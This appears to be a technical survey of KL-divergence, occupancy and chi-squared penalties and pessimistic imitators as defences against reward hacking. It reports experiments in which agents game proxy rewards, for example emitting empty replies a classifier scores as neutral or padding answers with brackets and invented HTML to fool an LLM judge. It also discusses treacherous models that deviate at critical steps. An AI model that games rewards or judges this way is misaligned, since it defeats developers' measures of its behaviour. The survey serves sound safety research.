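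The team first tried a fixed penalty per token. Once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the reward outweighed the penalty. A penalty strong enough to prevent this also stopped the agent from learning anything. They then built a policy with a hard KL budget for the episode. At every token, the network set how much of the remaining budget to use, and the program mixed the network's probabilities with Mixtral's to use that amount. During the first half of training, they raised the budget gradually from zero to its final value.

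Three experiments used a budget of 20 nats and four used a budget of 10. One of the 10-nat agents was discarded because it had learned to collect much less reward than the others.

The remaining agents drifted towards saying nothing. When the teacher is silent, the student usually is too, and the classifier rates an empty reply as neutral, which earns 0.5. Empty lines take few tokens, so many of them fit into an episode. The 20-nat agents also changed from double to single spacing between lines to fit in even more. The 10-nat agents' budget was too small to make that change or ensure silence every time, but they used nearly all of it to make silence more likely.

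In both cases, most of the KL divergence came from the first few replies. Once the transcript contains several empty lines, Mixtral assigns high probability to more of them, so continuing the pattern adds almost no KL divergence. The policy in the proof of Theorem 1 also incurs a one-time KL divergence when it switches.

GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows the share of comparisons each side won, with margins of error between 2 and 5 percentage points.

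| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat agent v. base | 11.3% v. 88.7% | 4.0% v. 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent v. base | 15.3% v. 84.7% | 29.0% v. 71.0% |
| 20-nat agent v. 10-nat agent | 17.7% v. 82.3% | 14.3% v. 85.7% |

Ten nats corresponds to a ratio of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations would include a teacher repeatedly saying nothing to a student who has just said "I didn't want to bother you." They therefore guess that the agent, though within 10 nats of the base model, was more than 10 nats from the process that generated the model's training text. Nobody can measure the divergence from that process. Mixtral's training text may also include worksheets and forms with a blank after each speaker's name, which would make silence less unusual in the data than it seems.

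The experiment supports the claims that an imitator gives some probability to simple behaviour its demonstrators would rarely show, and that an optimizer can increase that probability. It doesn't test the claim that behaviour is simple because it maximizes reward. Silence is simple for other reasons, and it earns a high reward only because of how this classifier treats empty text. The agents also didn't wait for an unprecedented event. Mixtral isn't an explicit Bayesian imitator, although its training minimizes the same divergence that a Bayesian would want to minimize.

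### Total budgets and per-token budgets

Longer conversations under the same total budget did not make the agents behave more normally, even though the average divergence per token was smaller. When the team retrained the agents on episodes of 512 tokens, the share of empty replies stayed about the same for the 10-nat agents and rose for the 20-nat agents. A longer episode leaves more time for the new behaviour after the agent switches to it.

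The 20-nat agents in long episodes had the same average divergence as the 10-nat agents in short ones, 0.039 nats per token, but their larger total allowed a switch that the 10-nat agents could not make. A per-token average is therefore a poor safety measure, because the same average allows a larger switch in a longer episode.

A penalty weakens in the same way as episodes get longer. Suppose a switch takes $D$ nats once and then gains an extra reward of $g$ on each of the $n$ remaining tokens. It pays off if

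$$g\,n > \beta D.$$

At $\beta=1$, with $D=10$ and $g=0.01$, the switch is worthwhile when more than 1,000 tokens remain. Deterring the same switch in an agent that works for 100,000 tokens would take a penalty a hundred times as strong. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend that developers think in terms of total KL divergence.

### An imitator that asks for help

Their proposed fix keeps the KL limit but changes the base policy to an imitator that is designed to underestimate the probability of every action. The imitator comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021).

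The imitator ranks its models of the demonstrator by weight. It keeps each model whose weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. For each action, it then takes the lowest probability that any of the remaining models gives:

$$\nu_\alpha(a\mid h) = \min_{\nu\,\in\,\text{top set}} \nu(a\mid h).$$

If the models disagree, these minimums add up to less than one, and the leftover probability is the chance that the imitator asks the demonstrator to act. Suppose three models of the shop's staff remain.

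| | Refuse | Offer repair | Promise refund | Ask staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 29% | 1% | – |
| Model B | 80% | 20% | 0% | – |
| Model C | 75% | 25% | 0% | – |
| Equal average | 75% | 24.7% | 0.3% | – |
| Pessimistic imitator | 70% | 20% | 0% | 10% |

The average assigns the false promise a small probability, which an optimizer could increase. The pessimistic imitator assigns it zero probability because one plausible model does.

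The guarantee follows from a single inequality. If the true demonstrator $\mu$ is among the top models, the minimum can't exceed the true probability of any action. A smaller number in the denominator makes the log-ratio larger, so for every policy $\pi$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\nu_\alpha) \;\ge\; \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu).$$

Any policy within a given KL budget of the pessimistic imitator is then within the same budget of the demonstrator. The true model stays in the top set forever with probability at least $1-\alpha/w(\mu)$, where $w(\mu)$ is its starting weight, so $\alpha$ must be much smaller than that weight to keep this bound close to 1. Cohen and colleagues describe the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

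The repair restores only the protection that a truly trusted base policy would give, so the agent can still make the demonstrator's rare actions much more common. Disagreement among the models also uses up the budget. In the shop, a policy that always answers without asking staff has a divergence of at least $\log(1/0.9)$, or 0.11 nats, so the agent needs the option of not acting.

Requests for help become rarer over time. If $\theta_t$ is the probability of asking at step $t$, the expected sum of $\theta_t^3$ over an infinite lifetime is finite. The imitator may still ask infinitely often. For example, asking with probability $1/\sqrt t$ would satisfy the condition and lead to about 2,000 requests in the first million steps.

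Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tested the imitator on a toy problem in which a travel agent recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, who leave if the recommendations no longer seem to match their tastes. The imitator had about half a million models of the travel agent. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help about 487 times per run, on roughly 4% of the recommendations, and no client left.

The proven bounds are far weaker than this performance. With the toy problem's settings, and assuming that all models start with equal weight, the upper bound on the sum of $\theta_t^3$ is about $2\times10^{50}$, although a sum over 32,768 steps can't exceed 32,768. Another theorem bounds how likely the imitator is to cause an event that the demonstrator would rarely cause. In this problem, that bound is informative only for events with a probability below roughly $e^{-6\times10^{19}}$.

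Both the guarantee and the bounds assume that one of the models matches the true demonstrator exactly, which is unrealistic when the demonstrator is a person. They also assume that the designers can estimate that model's starting weight. The full method is intractable. An ensemble of trained networks could stand in for the top set, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where catastrophes are possible without a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the plausible models. They have not tested the pessimistic base policy in any experiment.

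They also accept that keeping an agent from radically inhuman behaviour may limit superhuman performance. People can recognize a cure for malaria even if reaching it takes steps none of them would have thought of, but with this base policy the agent can only distinguish such steps from dangerous ones by asking.

### Objections to the pessimistic imitator

Much of the criticism came in replies to *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum by michaelcohen (2021). Inner alignment is the problem of making sure that training doesn't select a model with goals of its own.

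Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, worried that there would be too many requests for help. Some models might predict the demonstrator perfectly until a critical step and then predict something catastrophic. If these treacherous models diverge from the correct model at different steps, each may force a separate request. He thought the correct model might easily take 100 bits more to specify than a treacherous one, a tiny difference if models are a trillion bits long. About $2^{100}$ treacherous models could then outweigh the correct one, and the requests would never end in practice.

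Cohen replied that the correct model is probably the simpler one, since a treacherous model must compute both the truth and when to depart from it. Christiano answered that a part isn't always simpler than the whole, because a short program can generate a long one and run it. Neither had a way to measure the difference in complexity.

Vanessa Kosoy, who proposed quantilal control, sketched a rule that needs fewer requests, for demonstrators who have only two actions and always act the same way in the same situation. Christiano agreed that it solved the problem of too many requests in that case, but only if the treacherous models don't outweigh the true one by too large a factor. He gave significant probability to a factor of $2^{100}$ or more.

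Evan Hubinger objected that developers train networks by gradient descent, a local search that usually produces one network instead of a weighted collection of them. Training several networks may not help much, because networks from the same process tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence of safety. Kosoy replied that the problem exists even for perfect Bayesians, so solving it for them is progress. Kosoy also suggested training populations of networks from different random starting points.

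None of this implies that imitation alone is the main danger, since Theorem 1 concerns an optimizer added to an imitator. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) examine and reject six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans could cause human extinction.

### Attempts at something practical

One shortcut is to penalize an agent's KL divergence from several base models at once. According to *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025), this is equivalent to penalizing divergence from a single model, the weighted geometric mean of the base models, rescaled so that its probabilities add up to one. This is less cautious than taking the minimum of the models' probabilities. If two equally weighted models give a reply probabilities of 1% and 0.0001%, the geometric mean before rescaling is 0.01%,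 a hundred times the lower figure. Rescaling also removes the leftover probability that would have prompted a request for help. The experiments on this method used only two models.

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, come closer to the pessimistic rule with an algorithm that existing models can run. It draws a reply from one of $k$ models at random and accepts it with probability

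$$\frac{\text{average of the } s \text{ lowest probabilities the models give it}}{\text{average of all } k \text{ probabilities}}.$$

The method gives no answer after $R$ rejections. For any set of harmful replies, including replies nobody can recognize as harmful, the risk of giving one is at most $R$ times the average risk of the $s$ safest models. The user doesn't need to know which models those are.

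In a small test with 30 image prompts, one of three sources hid a credit card number in its pictures. Picking a source at random would return such a picture a third of the time. Consensus sampling with $s=2$ never did, and at $R=4$ it always returned a picture. The test was easy because the source that hid the number assigned its own coded picture a probability of one.

Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little, and that the overlap can shrink exponentially as texts get longer. The pessimistic imitator also has trouble with long texts. If its minimums add up to 0.99 at each token, it has less than a 1% chance of completing a 500-token reply without asking for help.

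Other work keeps the requests for help but doesn't use Bayesian methods. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) assume that an action the mentor considers right in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Even with this assumption, they prove that in general an algorithm must either ask constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn, the rate of asking and the risk of catastrophe beyond the mentor's own both go to zero over time. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends this to agents that also seek reward. These agents mostly follow an ordinary learning algorithm and ask for help in unfamiliar situations, which is where Theorem 1 places the danger.

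The reward model can also be pessimistic. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a reward model to avoid overrating replies. Training with a KL penalty produced a much better policy than training without it when the reward was an ordinary proxy, but a worse one when the reward was pessimistic.

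## Should an agent be held close in its actions or in the states it reaches?

An automatic insulin pump chooses a dose for a diabetic patient every few minutes. Suppose its designers want a healthy patient but train it on a proxy reward for keeping insulin costs low. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) simulated this case in *Correlated Proxies* and found that a policy can stay close to the base policy in its doses, giving only slightly less insulin each time, and still leave the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

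A simplified model shows how this happens. Suppose 1% of any excess glucose clears at each step, and random variation in the base policy's doses moves glucose by about 2 mg/dL (milligrams per decilitre). The trained policy gives slightly smaller doses, which add 0.4 mg/dL per step, a KL divergence of only 0.02 nats per step. But the excess builds up until it levels off around 40 mg/dL, where the 1% that clears equals the 0.4 mg/dL added. The excess is at least that large about 0.2% of the time under the base policy and half of the time under the trained policy. The KL divergence between the long-run glucose distributions is 4 nats, about 200 times the divergence for a single dose.

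A KL budget for the whole episode would limit this drift, because the states can't diverge by more than the total divergence of the actions that led to them. But a tight budget spread over months of doses would leave the pump almost no room to improve. It is more direct to limit how far the states themselves may shift.

### Occupancy measures

The occupancy measure of a policy is how often it visits each state and takes each action there, with later steps counting for less:

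$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}\{s_t=s,\ a_t=a\}\Big].$$

Here $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly later steps lose weight, and the factor $1-\gamma$ makes the values add up to one. With the same weighting, the average reward of a policy is

$$J(\pi,R) = \sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a).$$

Two policies with the same occupancy measure earn the same true reward, even if nobody knows what that reward is. Kosoy's quantilal control limited how often an agent visits each state by penalizing the largest ratio of the agent's visit frequency to a baseline policy's.

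### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

Designers usually choose a proxy because it tracks their goal under familiar behaviour. In a traffic simulator that Laidlaw and colleagues used, a few autonomous cars share a highway with human drivers. The goal is short commutes, and the proxy is average speed, which is higher when commutes are shorter under normal driving. When trained on speed alone, an autonomous car stops permanently on the on-ramp, so the highway flows freely but the cars behind it never arrive.

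Laidlaw and colleagues turn this observation into a definition. Let $Z$ be the true reward and $\tilde Z$ the proxy reward, each shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy's occupancy measure $\mu_0$. The proxy is $r$-correlated if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_0}\big[\tilde Z\,Z\big] = r > 0.$$

Such a proxy may be wrong by any amount in states the base policy never visits. A learned reward model meets the definition if it is accurate on the base policy's behaviour. If its mean squared error there is at most $\varepsilon$ times the variance of the true reward, then $r$ is at least $1-\varepsilon$.

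Let $G$ be a policy's gain in true reward over the base policy, and $\tilde G$ its gain in proxy reward, each in standard deviations. Their main theorem is

$$G \;\ge\; \frac1r\Big(\tilde G - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_0)}\Big), \qquad \chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_0) = \sum_{s,a}\frac{\big(\mu_\pi(s,a)-\mu_0(s,a)\big)^2}{\mu_0(s,a)}.$$

The proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which implies that moving from $\mu_0$ to $\mu_\pi$ changes the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Under the base policy, $\tilde Z - rZ$ has mean zero and variance $1-r^2$, so $\tilde G - rG$ is at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$. Rearranging gives the theorem.

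Maximizing the right-hand side is the same as maximizing

$$J(\pi,\tilde R) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_0)}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2},$$

where $\tilde R$ is the proxy reward and $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ its standard deviation under the base policy. The weaker the correlation, the stronger the penalty. The bound is zero for the base policy itself, so a policy that truly maximizes it can't earn less true reward than the base.

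The guarantee applies only when $\tilde G$ is large enough relative to the divergence. By the same inequality, $\tilde G$ is at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. A policy must achieve more than 60% of this maximum when $r=0.8$, and more than 95% when $r=0.3$, before the theorem guarantees any improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues also construct environments in which some policy improves on the base policy in both rewards but no policy gets a positive bound. The bound requires finite variances, which excludes the heaviest-tailed errors, and it gives no guarantee for a policy that visits states the base policy never reaches.

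### Why limits on actions give no such guarantee

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a negative result for penalties on the average divergence between action distributions. For any of the usual divergences, however it is scaled, there is an environment with an $r$-correlated proxy in which some policy improves the penalized objective but earns less true reward than the base policy.

The proof fixes the penalty and then uses an environment with a long enough horizon. At each step, the base policy has a small chance of moving from a good state to a bad one, where it stays. The other policy doubles that chance. If the base policy's chance is one in a thousand and $\gamma=0.999$, the divergence is less than 0.0004 nats per step. Yet the bad state's share of the time spent in these two states rises from a half to two thirds. The proxy assigns the bad state a higher reward than the good one, but it is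 accurate on enough other states to remain correlated with the true reward.

The choice between actions and states makes no difference in the way chat models are usually trained today. If a whole reply counts as one action, the two kinds of divergence are equal. If each token counts as an action, the KL divergence between occupancy measures equals the discounted sum of the per-token KL divergences, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text.

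Laidlaw and colleagues expect closeness in actions to differ from closeness in states for models that hold long conversations or use tools. Whether it does depends on what counts as a state. If the state is the whole transcript, the probabilities of the tools' outputs cancel from the ratio, as in the chain rule, and the two KL divergences stay equal. They can differ if the state is a condition of the world that many transcripts could produce, such as the balance in a customer's account.

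### Why chi-squared divergence punishes rare behaviour more

Chi-squared divergence is the average ratio between two policies, minus one, whereas KL divergence averages the ratio's logarithm. For example, one change to a policy might raise the time spent in a common state from 50% to 60%, while another raises the time spent in a very rare state from one in a million to 1%. The KL divergences are 0.020 and 0.082 nats, so KL penalizes the second change about four times as much. The chi-squared divergences are 0.04 and 100, a factor of 2,500. The objective takes the square root of the chi-squared divergence, which still leaves a factor of 50.

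Chi-squared limits fall between KL limits and the ratio caps of quantilizers in strictness. A chi-squared divergence of 9 implies a KL divergence of at most 2.3 nats, and a 0.1-quantilizer satisfies both limits. For a one-in-a-million disaster, the chi-squared limit allows a probability of up to 0.3%, compared with 20% under the KL limit alone and 0.001% under the quantilizer.

Under a penalty proportional to the chi-squared divergence, the best policy's ratio of new to old probability also grows linearly with the reward, rather than exponentially as under a KL penalty. The difference is small in practice when the bad behaviour is fairly common to begin with. For example, the shop's support assistant makes the false refund promise 1% of the time under its base policy. To reach an average rating of 0.76, it makes the promise 8% of the time under a KL penalty and 6% under a chi-squared one.

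### Experiments in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues compared these penalties in the traffic and glucose simulators and three other environments. In a pandemic simulator, the agent sets lockdown levels, and the proxy reward omits their political downsides. In a gridworld (a small grid of squares), a robot waters tomatoes and gets a high proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler that makes every tomato look watered. In the last, a 1.4-billion-parameter language model trained against a 70-million-parameter reward model, while an 8-billion-parameter reward model supplied the "true" reward.

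Computing an occupancy measure exactly is infeasible in the larger simulators, so the team trained a discriminator, a network that learns to tell the trained policy's states and actions from the base policy's. A perfect discriminator would output the log-ratio of the two occupancy measures. The team's method, occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO), uses the discriminator's output to calculate a penalty and subtracts it from the reward.

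The table shows the median true reward over five random seeds, using the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better.

| Policy | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Human feedback | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
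| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on state-action occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared on state-action occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| Trained on true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Action limits improved on the base policy in traffic and human-feedback training, and slightly in the gridworld. In the glucose and pandemic simulators, they prevented the collapse seen without a penalty but left the policy about as good as the base. Limiting occupancy produced most of the possible improvement for glucose. The choice between KL and chi-squared divergence hardly mattered there, but it mattered much more in the gridworld. In the pandemic simulator, the best result, −10.24, came from a KL penalty on states alone.

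For the language model, the main advantage of chi-squared was that its penalty strength was easier to choose. Strengths from 0.0008 to 0.08, a hundredfold range, all beat the base policy. With KL, only 0.025 and 0.08 did, and one of the five seeds at 0.025 ended in reward hacking, where its replies beat the base model's only 12% of the time. The team put a form of $k_3$ in the loss, which gives an incorrect gradient for KL, so KL might have done better with a correct one.

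### Choosing the penalty and the base policy

Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to choose each penalty strength, which designers normally can't do. The results depend heavily on this choice. In the glucose simulator, the chi-squared penalty on state-action occupancy beat the base policy at strengths from 0.005 to 0.025. It did worse than the base policy at 0.001, scoring −127,000, and at 0.05, scoring −113,300. A very strong penalty should reproduce the base policy, so the failure at 0.05 probably comes from errors in estimating the divergence or optimizing against it.

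In theory, $r$ determines the right penalty strength, and designers could estimate $r$ by measuring the true reward on a sample of the base policy's behaviour, but rare disasters make this risky. Suppose the proxy is perfect except for one event, which happens once in a million steps under the base policy and lowers the true reward by 100 standard deviations. The correlation is then about 0.995, and the penalty given by the theorem is $0.1\,\sigma_{\tilde R}$. But a sample of 10,000 steps has a 99% chance of not including the event, in which case the estimated correlation would be 1 and the penalty would be set to zero.

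A suitable penalty strength may not exist. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, asked whether any strength would rank a policy trained on the true reward above both a safe base policy and a policy that hacks the reward. Suppose the true-reward policy earns 5 more proxy reward than the base policy at a divergence of 2, and the hacking policy earns 20 more at a divergence of 4. The true-reward policy ranks above the base policy only if the strength is below 2.5, and above the hacking policy only if it is above 7.5, so no strength works. The penalty can produce the right ranking only if the hacking policy is much farther from the base policy than the true-reward policy is.

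In Opryshko and colleagues' tomato gridworld, a suitable penalty strength existed for at most three of ten seeds. In another gridworld, where the agent pushes rocks and diamonds, it existed for none. They only ranked these three policies and didn't train any policy with the penalty. Training might have found a different policy that improved on the base. Their result is still good evidence that the method is much less useful when the base policy is far from the intended behaviour. Their alternative, which screens each new experience before the agent learns from it, needs no trusted policy but does need some initial data free of reward hacking.

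The advantage of chi-squared over KL is also less certain than the theory suggests. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports a search over divergences and penalty strengths in the same kinds of environment, which selected KL penalties on state-action occupancy for traffic, glucose and the gridworld.

### Preparing for the worst correlated reward

ORPO trusts one proxy and adds a penalty. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead train a policy to do as well as possible under the worst true reward that has correlation $r$ with the proxy. This worst case has an exact formula:

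$$G \;\ge\; r\,\tilde G - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_0) - \tilde G^2}.$$

The term $\tilde G^2$ is the part of the divergence that went into raising the proxy. Only the remainder can lower the true reward through aspects that the proxy misses. With $r=0.8$, a chi-squared divergence of 1 and a proxy gain of 0.9, the older bound guarantees a true gain of 0.375 standard deviations, and the new one guarantees 0.46. The new bound changes which policy looks best, but it doesn't certify any policy that the old one couldn't, because both become positive at the same proxy gain.

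Liu and colleagues found that the original ORPO program had trained its discriminator too little, so the resulting policies still visited some states and actions that the base policy apparently never did. Training the discriminator properly improved the worst-case reward but not always the true reward, which fell in traffic and the gridworld. It also increased the time for a glucose run from about 7 hours to 37. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026), on a related class of problems, likewise calls estimating occupancy the main bottleneck when states and actions are continuous.

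In traffic, the new method raised the worst-case reward from about −19,600 to −268, measured in standard deviations of the true reward and excluding states the base policy never visited. The method trains on this quantity, so an improvement is expected. On the true reward, it did better than ORPO in the pandemic and glucose simulators and worse in the other three environments. This is a reasonably good result, since ORPO's penalty strength was chosen using the true reward and the new method's setting was not.

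The new method still requires choosing a value for $r$, and a bad choice leads to reward hacking again. Of nine values tried in the traffic environment, only 0.3 and 0.4 produced policies that beat the base policy. Liu and colleagues suggest starting with a moderate value when $r$ is unknown, but at 0.4 their policies did worse than the base policy in the pandemic simulator (−19.2 against −12.0) and in the glucose environment (−113,500 against −79,700). Picking the value with the best worst-case reward worked better, and gave a policy that beat the base policy in all five environments.

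A variant assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and acceleration, with unknown weights. This makes the worst case less extreme and shows which features a policy is exploiting. In the pandemic simulator, the variant achieved a true reward of −9.9, the best of the methods Liu and colleagues compared. Its worst-case performance was worse when the true reward included features missing from training.

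### Preference data and agents that use tools

Chi-squared penalties also have a separate justification in training on a fixed set of human preferences. Huang, Zhan, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, modify direct preference optimization, a method that trains a language model on pairs of better and worse replies without a separate reward model. The original method treats $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ as the reward of a reply. Theirs uses

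$$\beta\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_0} + \log\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}\right),$$

which corresponds to adding a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty. Making a reply a thousand times more likely then takes a reward difference of roughly $1{,}000\,\beta$ instead of $7\,\beta$, so small errors in the preference data can't push the policy as far.

Huang and colleagues prove that their method resists overoptimization. *SquareχPO* (2025), which extends the method to private and corrupted preference labels, explains that the original guarantee depends only on how well the data cover the single policy used for comparison. Huang and colleagues leave the extension to agents that act over many steps to future work.

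Current training of tool-using agents mostly limits actions. According to *TRACE* (2026), such agents are commonly trained with a KL-regularized objective that treats tool outputs as part of the environment. *TIER* (2026) trains a model to combine several tools using a per-token KL penalty of strength 0.04. For an agent that makes small changes to a database over hundreds of calls, a per-token penalty has the same weakness as a penalty on single insulin doses.

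*Drift No More?* (2025) measured how far models' word choices diverged from those of a reference model, GPT-4.1, over conversations of about ten turns. The KL divergence per turn levelled off at about 15 nats for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 17.5 for an 8-billion-parameter one. A stable divergence per turn doesn't show that the outcome is stable, since the insulin pump's divergence was constant too. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) bounds a shift in occupancy only within one turn and from the same starting history, so the bound doesn't cover drift that builds up from turn to turn. None of these four papers tests an occupancy penalty on a language-model agent.

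## What does the KL penalty do in the training of today's language models?

Developers of language models must decide whether to use a KL penalty at all. Ziegler and colleagues introduced the penalty for training against a learned model of human preferences. Much current training instead uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program can check the answers, as with mathematics problems that have known solutions or code that must pass tests. Many developers have dropped the penalty or made it very small for these tasks.

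### Why developers dropped the penalty

*DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source system for large-scale training, argues that a KL penalty makes sense when the aim is to fit a model's manner to human preferences, since the model should then stay near its starting point. But the penalty "is not necessary" when a model learns to reason at length, because the model moves far from that point anyway. Several later projects have followed this reasoning. *DAPO* also replaces the learned reward model with a rule that gives 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one, because learned reward models are prone to reward hacking.

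The two decisions fit together because one purpose of the penalty was to keep the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is valid, and a program that compares final answers doesn't become less accurate when the writing style changes. A model's tendency to move far from its starting point during training suggests that a penalty would hinder learning the task, but that movement could still harm behaviour that the answer checker ignores, such as refusing dangerous requests.

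*UloRL* (2025) follows *DAPO* in dropping the penalty for very long outputs, and *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) uses *DAPO* as its default algorithm. *AdaThinking-E* (2026) drops the penalty because doing so "ensures better exploration", which is a stronger reason than the original one. These projects still limit single updates, but not the total change. With the settings in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, the objective gives no further credit for making a token more than 1.28 times, or less than 0.8 times, as likely as it was under the policy that sampled it.

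Larger developers disagree about whether to keep the penalty. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the teams behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo, two families of open models, dropped it for tasks with rule-based rewards, while the Kimi team kept it for training stability. The DeepSeek-V3.2 report describes a corrected estimator for the penalty, which suggests that its developers still had a use for one. This evidence doesn't show what the developers of the leading closed models do. The experiments below used open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and their results may not carry over to much larger ones.

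### What a very small penalty can do

Researchers who keep the penalty for mathematics often set $\beta$ between 0.0001 and 0.001. The formula for the best policy shows how little this restrains a model. Let a correct answer earn 1 and a wrong one 0, and let the base policy solve a problem with probability $p$. The best policy multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, so

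$$\pi^*(\text{correct}) = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}.$$

If the base policy succeeds 10% of the time, the best policy succeeds 23% of the time at $\beta=1$, 99.96% at $\beta=0.1$, and practically always at $\beta=0.001$. This fits the finding in *ARMOR* that a KL penalty strength of 1 stopped a model from improving.

For small $\beta$, the best policy is the base policy conditioned on answering correctly, which has a KL divergence of $\log(1/p)$, or 2.3 nats in this example. At $\beta=0.001$, the penalty for those 2.3 nats is only 0.0023, while the reward rises by 0.9. The penalty can still discourage drift that doesn't raise the reward, since an extra 100 nats would add 0.1 to the penalty. But a trick that required those 100 nats would still be a net gain if it raised the success rate by more than ten percentage points.

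In an idealized case, a policy stays close to its base without a KL penalty. Suppose each update multiplies a reply's probability by an exponential in its reward and then rescales. The probabilities of all correct answers grow by the same factor, so the policy approaches the base policy conditioned on a correct answer. Its divergence from the base on that problem never exceeds $\log(1/p)$, where $p$ is the base policy's probability of answering correctly. Real training differs because ordinary gradient steps favour replies that are already common, small samples add noise, and a change learned on one prompt affects the model's behaviour on others. Researchers therefore have to measure how far an unpenalized model moves.

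In *Self-Aligned Reward*, Han, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) compared training with a KL penalty ($\beta=0.001$) and without one. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on mathematics with three rewards. Its accuracy, averaged over five benchmarks, was 41.5% before training.

| Reward | Accuracy with penalty | Accuracy without | Tokens per answer with penalty | Tokens without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
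| Correctness | 53.4% | 54.0% | 763 | 779 |
| Correctness and brevity | 52.6% | 52.8% | 572 | 634 |
| Correctness and "self-aligned" reward | 54.1% | 53.3% | 602 | 560 |

The self-aligned reward favours answers that are much more predictable to the model with the question than without it, which tends to make them short and relevant. Removing the KL penalty changed accuracy by less than one percentage point in every case, so the differences could be noise. Still, with the self-aligned reward, the model trained without the penalty wrote shorter answers and got fewer right, which suggests it may have optimized the extra reward at the expense of correctness.

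Han and colleagues conclude that training doesn't move the model far from its base even without the KL penalty. Accuracy on mathematics tests is weak evidence for this, because a model can change greatly in ways those tests don't measure.

### Rule-based rewards and judges

The penalty matters much more when the policy can exploit flaws in the reward. Ackermann and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and scored their answers in two ways. One was a rule that checked the answer and its format. The other was a judge, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that saw the correct answer and gave a score from 1 to 5. The table shows true accuracy on test questions.

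| Training | 0.5B, rule | 1.5B, rule | 0.5B, judge | 1.5B, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

When the rule scored answers, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by eight percentage points and barely affected the larger model's. When the judge scored them, the larger model's accuracy fell to 1.9% without the penalty, far below where it started, and rose to 55.5% with it. Models trained without the penalty had learned to get high scores by using excessive brackets and invented HTML tags, even though the judge was given the correct answer. Developers who drop the penalty for judge-scored tasks, as is done for rule-checked mathematics, therefore take a serious risk.

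The penalty also helped when the reward came from a learned model. GPT-4.1 Nano compared each model's replies with reference replies on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark of general instructions. The 1.5-billion-parameter model won 20.6% of comparisons before reinforcement learning, 21.7% after training without the penalty, and 27.6% after training with it. A 3-billion-parameter model won 26.3%, 44.2% and 52.8%, respectively.

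All these runs used early stopping, so the penalty seems to have done more than end training sooner. Gao and colleagues, however, had found that the penalty acted much like early stopping in their setting. Ackermann and colleagues searched for the best penalty strength for each model size, which may explain part of the difference.

### Looking for flat rewards

Gradient regularization, the strongest method in the table, doesn't refer to a base policy. If $J$ is the expected proxy reward, it maximizes

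$$J - \gamma\,\lVert\nabla J\rVert^2,$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength. The second term steers training away from steep places, where a small change in the policy would change the reward a lot.

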